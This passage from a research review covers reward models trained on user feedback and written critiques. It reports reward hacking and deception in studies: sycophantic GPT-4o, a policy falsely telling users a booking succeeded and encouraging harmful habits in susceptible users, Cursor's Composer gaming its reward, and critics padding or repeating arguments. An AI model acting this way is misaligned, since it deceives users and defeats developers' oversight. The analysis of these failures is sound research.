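| INF-ORM, 70B | Llama 3.1 | 54.0 | 95.1 | 64.2 |

WildReward had the highest score on RM-Bench Hard, and INF-ORM had the highest on RewardBench. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward resists superficial style because real users complain about answers that are long but wrong. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because WildReward starts from Qwen3, a newer language model than its competitors use, and some of its accuracy may come from Qwen3's earlier training. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers would have to train the same base model once on users' replies and once on pairwise preferences.

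The policy experiment has a similar limitation, because its largest gains were on Alpaca Eval 2.0 and Arena Hard, where an LLM judge rather than a person compares the answers. Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 prompts. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring answer more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one. Its average result on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM supplied the scores. Its score rose from 33.1 to 41.3 on Alpaca Eval 2.0 and from 55.7 to 63.5 on Arena Hard. So scores derived from users' replies can improve a policy, at least by these measures.

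In a more controlled experiment, Peng and colleagues built pairs of datasets of equal size, where one dataset in each pair came from ten times as many people as the other. Reward models trained on data from more people were consistently more accurate. This supports collecting feedback from many users instead of relying on a few dozen contractors. But people also ask about different things, so the benefit may come from more varied requests as well as more varied judgments.

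### Complaints about refusals

Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a neighbor's email account, the chatbot declines, and the user replies, "You're useless." A reward model trained to take this complaint at face value learns to favor helping with such requests.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect by training their smaller, 4-billion-parameter reward model without the check on refusals. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it preferred the right response.

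| Training data | Harmful request, refusal is right | Harmless request, answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| With the check | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without the check | 28.5 | 97.0 |

Without the check, the reward model almost always scored an answer above a refusal, which is why its accuracy on harmless requests was 97%. With the check, it distinguished the two kinds of request much better, and the average of the two accuracies rose from 63% to 81%. However, it also scored a refusal higher for 28% of harmless requests, so a policy trained against it might refuse too often.

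The 572 corrected labels are only 0.3% of the dataset, but they could have such a large effect because refusals are rare. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that fewer than 1% of the WildChat answers it sampled were refusals. If that also holds for WildReward's data, it contains fewer than 1,900 refusals, and the check corrected at least 30% of them. The labels for refusals could therefore be badly biased even though very few labels were wrong overall.

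The exact size of the effect is uncertain. When Peng and colleagues left out the recovered praise instead, accuracy on harmful requests fell to 68.3%, although that step was not designed to deal with refusals. When they left out both steps, accuracy was 39.7%, higher than when they left out only the check. The reward model's treatment of refusals seems sensitive to small changes in the data.

Praise can be biased in the same direction. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising models for going along with improper requests, and sometimes using praise to coax a model into doing something harmful. WildReward's check covers only complaints, so it would leave this praise in the data.

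Other users simply leave. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated how much refusals contribute to this. Language models sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, partly at random, so comparing what users do next approximates an experiment. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, seven showed that a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and six showed no clear effect. The complaints in a chat log come only from users who stayed, which is another case of selection bias.

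Switching to comparisons would not solve the problem if the same users made them. Kireyev cites an analysis by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two models a question and choose the better answer. Refusing on ethical grounds reduced a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. The bias arises because the person judging the refusal is the one who wanted the answer. Paid labellers who judge responses to other people's requests have less reason to resent a refusal.

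People may even be happier with a false answer than with none. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of 18 responses. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied when the system said it was unable to answer. They rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones but still found them more satisfying than refusals. The experiment used ratings, not written complaints, and the system refused because it lacked knowledge, not for safety reasons. The results suggest that training on satisfaction could discourage a chatbot from admitting that it doesn't know.

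Some complaints about proper refusals are fair, because a chatbot can handle a proper refusal badly. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated different ways of handling sensitive requests. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The six reward models in the study scored this approach too low. WildReward checks only whether the request was harmful, so it treats a complaint about an abrupt refusal as the user's mistake. The text of the complaint could show whether the user objected to the decision or to how the chatbot explained it.

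### When approval becomes the target

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because it made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the clicks may not have been the only cause.

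OpenAI's tests missed the problem. None of its pre-release tests checked for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users' reactions were positive. It finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. A developer that uses approval both to train a model and to decide whether to release it has no way to catch a model that has become too good at winning approval.

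Sycophancy extends beyond that update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Users also trusted the sycophantic models more, so their feedback could reinforce sycophancy.

Meta ran a more controlled test, which Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would mark an answer with a heart. Users did so for only about 0.1% of messages, and the researchers counted every other message as a negative example. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a lack of feedback is poor evidence of dislike, because a satisfied user may do nothing.

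Even so, the reward model's average score correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in the rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues then trained policies with different weights on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
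| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the policy learned to say goodbye, sometimes right after the user's greeting. This is a slightly unusual case of over-optimization because real users' approval rose along with the predicted reward while helpfulness fell. The reward model predicted users' clicks correctly, but the clicks were an incomplete measure of quality.

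Han and colleagues also found that their reward model penalized proper refusals. Filtering the training data for safety helped only slightly, unlike WildReward's check. One likely reason is that users almost never give a refusal a heart, so removing bad examples leaves the reward model with hardly any good refusals to learn from. Meta relied on the separate safety reward instead.

OpenAI and Meta used clicks, but rewards based on text can cause similar problems. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the messages that people sent to BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Meta. Each classifier predicted a different feature of the user's next message, and the researchers used it to choose the best of 20 possible answers. When they chose answers likely to get any reply, the share of controversial answers rose from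 17% to 24.5%, perhaps because provocation keeps people talking. The share fell to 8.5% when they chose answers likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words. Much therefore depends on which feature of the text a developer rewards. Joy was the safer choice here, but a model trained much harder to produce joyful replies from users could well end up flattering them.

### Learning whom to manipulate

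A policy that tries a little too hard to please every user is easy to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) tested whether a policy could instead learn to treat a few susceptible users differently. A language model played the users and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The policy, Llama 3 8B, answered these users, trained on their clicks and repeated the process with new conversations.

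In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the policy learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful habit such as drug use, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the policy learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their habit, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

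Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even at 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the policy from lying, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, partly because their prompts don't contain the cues that trigger the behavior.

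These experiments show that models can learn such a strategy, but they don't show that it is common. All the feedback came from simulated users, whom the researchers had instructed to reward bad behavior. The 2% result weakens this objection, because only a small minority of real users would need to behave like the simulated ones. The models were also small, though the researchers found similar problems in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

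More recent systems, such as *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), learn from users continuously. A language model reads each reply and converts it into a reward of +1, 0 or −1, which trains the policy while people are using it. This does use text, but *OpenClaw-RL* tested the personal assistant version on simulated users and measured how quickly it adapted to their preferences, not manipulation.

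*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on interactions with real users, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%, and the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.3%. Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

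Composer's users can run the code and see whether it works, so they are hard to fool for long. The simulated traveler with no ticket had no such evidence, and a written reply would have been as misleading as a click. Someone who believes the flight is booked will write "Great, thanks", and WildReward's method would record a 4. Reading the text more carefully can't fix this, because the user doesn't yet know that anything is wrong. A developer would need later evidence, such as whether the code was still in use or whether the traveler came back to complain.

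## Teaching reward models the reasons people give

WildReward reduces each complaint to a number and discards the words. A generative reward model can use the words, because developers can compare its critique with a person's critique of the same answers. This should help most when the model picks the right answer for a bad reason.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Rewarding only the final result works well in mathematics, where a bad argument rarely leads to the right number because so many wrong numbers are possible. But when there are only two possible verdicts, a worthless argument leads to the right one about half the time.

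If a model has sound reasons for half of its verdicts and guesses the rest, it will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its right verdicts will be lucky guesses. An outcome reward reinforces the arguments given for those guesses as strongly as the sound ones.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, from January 2026, measured how often models give flawed critiques alongside correct verdicts. The researchers used HelpSteer3, a public dataset from 2025 in which annotators compared two answers and explained their preference in writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's critique with the human one, and a critique counted as flawed if its main arguments did not match closely enough. By this standard, critiques were flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a generative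 reward model. On 500 mathematics problems, by contrast, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

In one of the paper's examples, a model compares two explanations of the French Revolution. The human critic prefers answer A because answer B blames the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. The model also chooses A, but it rates both answers as factually correct and bases its choice on A's structure. If training rewards that reasoning, the model may later choose a false answer over a true one because the false one is better organized.

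A critique counts as "flawed" here if it differs from the human critique, but it may still be correct, because a model may find a good reason that the annotator didn't mention. The researchers checked the method on 49 critiques they had labeled by hand, and Gemini's comparison matched their labels on 45. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%, so the percentages of flawed critiques are approximate.

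### Comparing critiques point by point

The paper's method, RM-NLHF, adds a process reward for critiques that resemble human ones. For each pair of answers, training has five steps.

1. The reward model writes eight assessments, each with a critique and a verdict.
2. GPT-5 mini lists the decisive arguments in each critique and in the human critique, leaving out minor ones. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, only that error counts.
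3. GPT-5 mini counts the matches. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same answer.
4. It combines the counts into an *F1 score*, which is high only if the model's critique includes most of the human arguments and few others.
5. An assessment with the wrong verdict earns 0. One with the right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if its F1 score is above 0.5.

*Precision* is the share of the model's arguments that match a human one, and *recall* is the share of the human arguments that the model found. The F1 score is

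$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose an annotator prefers B, the short answer about the Eiffel Tower, because A gives the wrong year, and GPT-5 mini treats the wrong year as a fatal error. A critique then has one human argument to match. The table shows the scores of four critiques that all reach the right verdict, assuming GPT-5 mini counts every argument in them as decisive.

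| Arguments in the model's critique | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has the wrong year | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A has the wrong year; B is shorter | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| A has the wrong year; B is shorter; B is more neutral | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 | No |
| B is shorter; B is more neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The third critique finds the fault but buries it among other arguments, so it narrowly misses the bonus.

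The bonus changes what the model learns because training compares each assessment's reward with its group's average. Suppose six of the eight assessments reach the right verdict, but only four of those six have sound critiques. With outcome rewards alone, the average is 0.75 and all six right verdicts are 0.25 above it, so training reinforces them equally. With a bonus of 0.5, the average rises to 1. The four sound assessments are then 0.5 above it and the two wrong verdicts are 1 below. The two right verdicts with unsound critiques are at the average, so training no longer reinforces them.

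The reward model learned to exploit the process reward. When the researchers scored critiques on recall alone, it listed too many arguments so that some would match. Under the F1 score, long training runs produced critiques that kept repeating the same argument. The process reward rose while the verdicts got worse, which is over-optimization of a critic rather than a policy. The researchers then told GPT-5 mini to give zero to any critique that repeats itself.

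### Pairs without a human critique

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the main training set had human critiques. For the rest, the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward an assessment would have received if a human critique had been available. Its input is the prompt, both answers and the reward model's critique. As before, an assessment gets a bonus only if its verdict is right.

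MetaRM has to keep learning during training because, as the reward model improves, its critiques differ from those MetaRM first learned to score. A version that the researchers froze at the start became less accurate, so at every step they updated MetaRM on the pairs with human critiques before using it on the pairs without them.

The researchers split HelpSteer3 in half and ignored the critiques in one half. A simpler approach, using the critique bonus for the half with critiques and outcome rewards alone for the other, produced a worse reward model than using outcome rewards for everything. They attribute this to conflicting signals, presumably because a weak critique with a right verdict was good enough in one half but not in the other. Using MetaRM for the half without critiques raised average accuracy by about 2 percentage points for both models they tried, with results comparable to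 having human critiques for every pair.

This failure could also affect methods that use naturally occurring critiques. People comment on some things and ignore others, so a dataset built from their comments will nearly always be incomplete. Adding comments only where they exist could do more harm than leaving them all out.

### What the critique reward adds

In its cleanest comparison, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trains the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without the process reward. The process reward raises average accuracy across the seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%, a gain of about 1.9 points. The paper reports 64.8%, which would be a gain of 3.2 points, but that figure averages only the first six benchmarks.

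Accuracy rose on every benchmark, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. The smallest gain was on LitBench, where the model predicts which of two pieces of creative writing got more upvotes. Spangher and colleagues found that upvotes on stories depend heavily on qualities that are hard to state, which could explain why stated reasons helped so little. But accuracy on another writing benchmark rose by 2.0 points, so the evidence that stated reasons help less with writing is weak.

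The critiques changed more noticeably. The model trained with the process reward used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on the HelpSteer3 validation set, compared with 1,633 for the model trained on outcomes alone. The process-reward model used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

Even a small gain in a reward model's accuracy can make a large difference to the answers it selects. The researchers had a language model write several programs for each problem in HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, and used each reward model to pick the best. Without selection, 77.1% of the programs passed their tests.

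| Programs to choose from | Picked by the outcome-only model | Picked by RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

The outcome-only model did slightly worse when it had more programs to choose from, while RM-NLHF did much better. This is strong evidence because running a program shows whether it works, without an LLM judge. The differences were smaller in mathematics, where the answer chosen from eight was right 67.6% of the time with RM-NLHF and 66.0% with the outcome-only model.

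The researchers also used each reward model to train a policy for 100 steps. Four LLM judges, but no people, then compared the two policies' answers on Arena-Hard. On average, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons, lost 39.4%, and tied the rest. The margin ranged from about 5 points with one judge to 23 with another, so its size is uncertain. The winning policy wrote shorter answers, which rules out the common explanation that judges favored length.

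The process reward made each training step 26% slower for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% slower for a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers also had to pay for GPT-5 mini's comparisons.

### Turning critiques into criteria

RM-NLHF reduces each human critique to a yes or no about whether the model's critique resembles it. *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, uses more of what the critic wrote. It uses Qwen3.7-Max, a large language model, to turn 12,000 HelpSteer3 critiques into rubrics. Each rubric lists up to five points that a good critique of that pair of responses should make, such as "Response A gives the wrong opening year".

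A smaller model, the rubric generator, learned to write these lists from the prompt and the two answers alone. It can therefore write a rubric for a pair that no one has critiqued. Another model, the verifier, checks the reward model's critique against the rubric and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the score is

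$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose a rubric has four points, and a critique makes two of them correctly, omits one and gets one wrong. The score is 4/(4 + 1 + 2), or 0.57. If the critique had omitted the fourth point instead of getting it wrong, the score would be 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67, so an error lowers the score more than an omission does. An assessment with the right verdict receives 1 plus half of this score, while one with the wrong verdict receives 0.

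Unlike RM-NLHF's F1 score, this formula ignores arguments that aren't in the rubric. A critique could add several false claims without losing credit, as long as they didn't contradict a listed point. The trained model doesn't seem to have padded its assessments, which were about as long as those of rival models, but any extra claims could still be false.

The rubric generator keeps training alongside the reward model. On the critiqued pairs, it receives a reward when its rubrics rank the model's assessments in the same order as the rubrics derived from human critiques. On the other 48,000 pairs, it receives a reward when its rubrics give higher scores to assessments with the right verdict.

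EnGRICH also uses the rubric when all eight of the reward model's assessments of a pair reach the wrong verdict. These assessments all earn zero, so comparing them teaches the model nothing. The method picks one of them at random, shows the model which points its critique missed or got wrong, and has it try again without telling it which answer people preferred. If the new verdict is right, the new assessment replaces the old one, and the model learns to produce it without the hints.

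These retries partly bring back the original problem. Since there are only two verdicts and the first was wrong, a model that switches its verdict will be right. The EnGRICH paper acknowledges that a successful retry doesn't prove the critique has improved.

### EnGRICH's results

The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two base models. The last four rows remove one part of EnGRICH at a time.

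| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| EnGRICH without retries | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| EnGRICH without the process reward | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| EnGRICH with rubrics used only on critiqued pairs | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| EnGRICH with a frozen rubric generator | 66.2 | 66.7 |

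EnGRICH was about 3 points more accurate than both RM-NLHF and outcome rewards. RM-NLHF hardly differed from outcome rewards, with a gain of 0.3 points for one base model and a loss of 0.2 for the other. In the original RM-NLHF paper, the gain was 1.9 points. The results may differ because the rerun used a third as many human critiques and different base models, or because researchers have less reason to tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Whatever the cause, the benefit of RM-NLHF seems to depend on the conditions.

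Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the human critiques and verdicts made it less accurate than it had been before this training. The human critiques were more useful as a standard for checking the model's own critiques than as examples to copy.

The researchers also reran RC-GRPO, a method that rewards agreement with human reasons but can train only on pairs that have a human critique. With 12,000 pairs, it reached 65.9% on Qwen3-4B, the same as outcome rewards with all 60,000, but it was 0.8 points behind on Gemma3-12B. The critiques may therefore have made up for having four-fifths fewer pairs on Qwen3-4B. The researchers did not test outcome rewards on the same 12,000 pairs, which would be needed to confirm this.

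The most informative ablation froze the rubric generator after it had learned from the human critiques. The resulting reward models were about as accurate as those trained on outcomes alone. Most of EnGRICH's gain therefore depends on refining the rubrics during training, when four-fifths of the pairs have only a preference label.

To test whether EnGRICH needs the human critiques, the researchers varied their number from zero to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 preferences. They report that more critiques consistently improved both the accuracy of the verdicts and the quality of the model's critiques. This is good evidence that the critiques help, but some of the gain could come from Qwen3.7-Max's own knowledge of what makes a good rubric. Qwen3.7-Max converted the critiques into rubrics, so with no critiques, the rubric generator and verifier got no initial training on its output.

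EnGRICH also reduced the share of correct verdicts that came with flawed critiques. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, adding the process reward lowered this share from 26% to 17% for Gemma3-12B and from 34% to 28% for Qwen3-4B. A more detailed measure breaks each human critique into three to seven points and checks how many the model's critique covers. Even EnGRICH's critiques had an F1 score of only 0.18 to 0.19 on it. The models often found the main reason for a preference but missed much of what else the annotators said, so how flawed their critiques look depends heavily on the measure.

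The improvement carried over to policies when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with each reward model. On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit, the model scored 84.8% before this training, 83.7% after training with the outcome-only reward model, 84.1% with RM-NLHF, and 87.1% with EnGRICH. The policy trained with EnGRICH also did best on two benchmarks with LLM judges, including one for creative writing.

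### Full feedback compared with scores alone

RM-NLHF and EnGRICH add critiques to preferences. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, instead compare a reward model that learns from an expert's full written feedback with one that learns only from the expert's scores. Their expert is a stronger language model.

They studied two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued them and scored them from 0 to 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The reward model, which they call a proxy because it stands in for the expert, started from the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

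Training alternates between the proxy and the policy.

1. The expert critiques and scores a few thousand of the policy's answers.
2. The proxy learns to reproduce the expert's whole response, including the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score itself.
3. The policy trains against the proxy for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert assesses a fresh batch of the policy's answers, the proxy learns from this feedback, and the policy continues training.

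Ye and Benton first trained each policy on the expert's scores, without a proxy, as a benchmark for the other methods. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but it required an expert score for every answer, on the order of 100,000 in total. They then calculated how much of that improvement each of the other methods recovered. The table shows this share and how many times fewer expert assessments each method needed.

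| What the proxy learned from | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric based on the expert's feedback | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Full feedback, smaller batches | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Full feedback, larger batches | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Putting the feedback into a rubric helped with stories but not with research plans, where the proxy did just as well with the original instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a stronger model than Qwen3-8B and probably had less to learn from written guidance. Training the proxy on the feedback worked much better in both cases.

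Ye and Benton also tested a proxy that learned only from the expert's scores on the story task, with as many expert assessments as in the larger batches. After every update, the policy over-optimized against this proxy within 200 steps, and the expert's scores began to fall. Each new batch of scores brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the two soon diverged again. The proxy that learned from full feedback was much more robust and went 800 steps between updates.

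The two proxies also differed in how they scored stories. The proxy trained on full feedback wrote a critique before scoring, while the scores-only proxy produced a number directly through an extra layer. Writing a critique first could make a proxy harder to exploit even if it had learned only from scores. A fairer test would let both proxies write critiques but train only one on the expert's text. RM-NLHF's comparison with outcome rewards is close to this test and showed a smaller benefit.

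Another variant is more encouraging for critiques without scores. Ye and Benton showed the proxy the expert's written feedback but not the score, and had it write its own assessment and score. They then trained the proxy to produce the same assessment without the feedback. This recovered about 80% of the improvement, as much as training on the same number of critiques with scores. The feedback evidently conveyed how good the expert thought each story was.

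Fresh feedback also mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted the policy from the beginning, only proxies that had been given critiques of later stories, as well as of the untrained policy's stories, could recover the full improvement. Old reviews of people's work are even less like what a policy writes late in training, so they may not be enough to prevent over-optimization.

Using a language model as the expert made the experiments affordable, but it limits what they show about people. The model followed the same instructions each time and wrote a long, detailed critique of every story, whereas human experts get tired, disagree with each other and leave things out. The expert's own scores were also the measure of success, so the results show that the policy learned to write stories that Claude Opus rates highly, not that people would enjoy them. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

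Human experts would still have a lot of work to do, even with this reduction. Ye and Benton's figures imply that direct training used about 150,000 expert scores, so a twentieth as many critiques would be about 7,500. Writing them would take 375 hours at three minutes each, which is roughly how long Scheurer and colleagues' annotators needed for a short comment.

### Can models write the critiques instead?

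If language models can write critiques that train a good reward model, developers may not need human ones. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues tested an early version of this idea in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024). They took 5,000 human preferences and had a language model write a short critique of each answer. The reward model then read each answer together with its critique before scoring it.

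A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo did better on RewardBench than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. By this measure, one pair with good critiques was as useful as about 40 ordinary pairs. The advantage depended on the critic. With critiques from Command R+, a weaker model, 5,000 pairs did as well as about 90,000 without critiques, and the benefit almost disappeared when both reward models had 200,000 pairs. Critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat made a small reward model worse. Critiques also didn't improve the average score of a reward model that started from Command R, which had already learned from many preferences.

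The figure of 40 overstates what the reward model learned, because the model also read GPT-4 Turbo's critiques during the test and some of its accuracy came from them. But the critic's judgment can't explain all of the accuracy. When Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score the answers itself, it did much worse on reasoning problems than the reward models that read its critiques.

They did not compare model-written critiques with human ones. The 49 hand-labeled critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* offer a small test of what human text adds. The table shows how often two language models agreed with the researchers about whether each critique was correct.

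| Judge | Without the human critique | With the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |

Both judges did much better when they could see the annotator's critique, so the critiques contained information that the models had not worked out for themselves. The stronger judge benefited less. Today's models are stronger still and may need less help, at least with facts and logic that they can check. They can't check claims about what people value in the same way. The RM-NLHF researchers say that human critiques may prove unnecessary.

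### Critiques written on request

All the human critiques in RM-NLHF and EnGRICH were elicited and explain a recorded preference. Because the critiques and preference labels concern the same pairs and serve the same purpose, the studies offer a good comparison of critiques with labels alone, but they do not test naturally occurring critiques.

RM-NLHF's scoring method would probably work poorly on naturally occurring critiques. An annotator who has to explain a preference will usually give the decisive reason, but a colleague who checks a program only for security flaws won't mention that it is slow. If the reward model's critique includes the slowness, this correct observation counts as a mismatch, which lowers the model's precision and therefore its F1 score. Scoring only recall would avoid the penalty, but the reward model exploited that measure by listing as many arguments as it could.

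Both methods also need a human verdict, because they reward a critique only when the model's verdict is right. Many naturally occurring critiques don't include a verdict, and most discuss a single piece of work, so there is no second answer to compare. Referees' reports on scientific papers, which researchers have used to train reviewer models, fit better because they often include a score or a recommendation to accept or reject.

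## Changing a model directly from a critique

A developer can use a critique to improve a policy directly in two ways, without a separate score or the human verdict that RM-NLHF and EnGRICH require. Suppose an editor responds to a paragraph the policy wrote by noting that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. A language model can correct the paragraph, and the policy can be trained on the corrected version. Alternatively, the developer can work out which words in the original paragraph the policy would have avoided if given the comment, and make those words less probable.

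### Learning from rewritten answers

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of a method they later named *imitation learning from language feedback*. They used it to improve GPT-3's summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. After a person comments on a summary, the method has three steps.

1. A language model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes 20 revised summaries.
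2. A program picks the revision that is closest in meaning to the comment.
3. GPT-3 learns to produce that revision from the post alone.

In the last step, the model learns to write the better summary without seeing the comment, so the improvement lasts. After training with only 100 comments, GPT-3 wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% when it was trained to imitate the uncorrected summaries. But the test covered only 100 posts, so each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points. The researchers also wrote the comments themselves.

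In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 5,000 comments from paid annotators. These comments were more varied, and choosing the revision closest in meaning to the comment no longer worked better than choosing at random. The researchers instead had a language model judge which of five revisions best addressed the comment. With 100 comments, the trained model did worse than the model that wrote the original summaries, so the 2022 result did not replicate. The table shows the results with 5,000 comments.

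| Method | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the original summaries | 22.5% |
| Imitating those summaries | 27.3% |
| Imitating human summaries | 28.9% |
| Imitating revisions based on comments | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model picking the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The human summaries were also harder to beat this time. People preferred them 72% of the time to the Reddit users' own summaries, which were used for comparison in 2022.

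The reward model in the last row learned from annotators' choices between two summaries. Using it to pick from 64 summaries by the original model worked better than any imitation method alone, although generating 64 summaries per post takes much more computation. Combining comments with choices worked best, which suggests each contributed something the other lacked. But the 50.8% comes from a separate evaluation, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows.

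Much of the improvement in the revisions came from trying again. People preferred a revision to the original summary 59% of the time when the model had no comment and 64% when it had one. The comment had a clearer effect on whether revisions addressed the annotator's main complaint, which they did 50% of the time with the comment and 31% without it.

### Rewrites from real conversations

Annotators wrote those comments on request. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to chat users' unprompted replies, in an approach called *reinforcement learning from human interaction* (RLHI). A language model first picked out the WildChat messages that repeat a request with feedback. Llama 3.1 8B then revised its answer to suit each one. Its instructions were to keep the answer to a similar length and to follow safety guidelines even if the user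 suggested otherwise.

Imitation uses only the improved answer. RLHI also uses the original, by treating the pair as a preference for the rewrite. It trains the policy with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. The score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ comes from the policy's own probabilities:

$$\text{score}(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

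Here $\pi$ is the policy during training, $\pi_0$ is the policy before training, and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ may drift from $\pi_0$. Both answers start with a score of 0. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the rewrite while halving that of the original, their scores differ by 0.14, and the formula gives the rewrite a 53% chance of being preferred. Training continues to raise this probability.

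RLHI also gives the policy a *persona*, a summary of how the user likes the assistant to respond. A language model writes it from the user's past messages, in up to five points. In a second version of RLHI, called user-based rewards, the policy writes 64 answers to a request, an existing reward model scores them using the persona, and DPO trains the policy on the best and worst. This version can learn from a request even if the user never replied to the assistant's answer.

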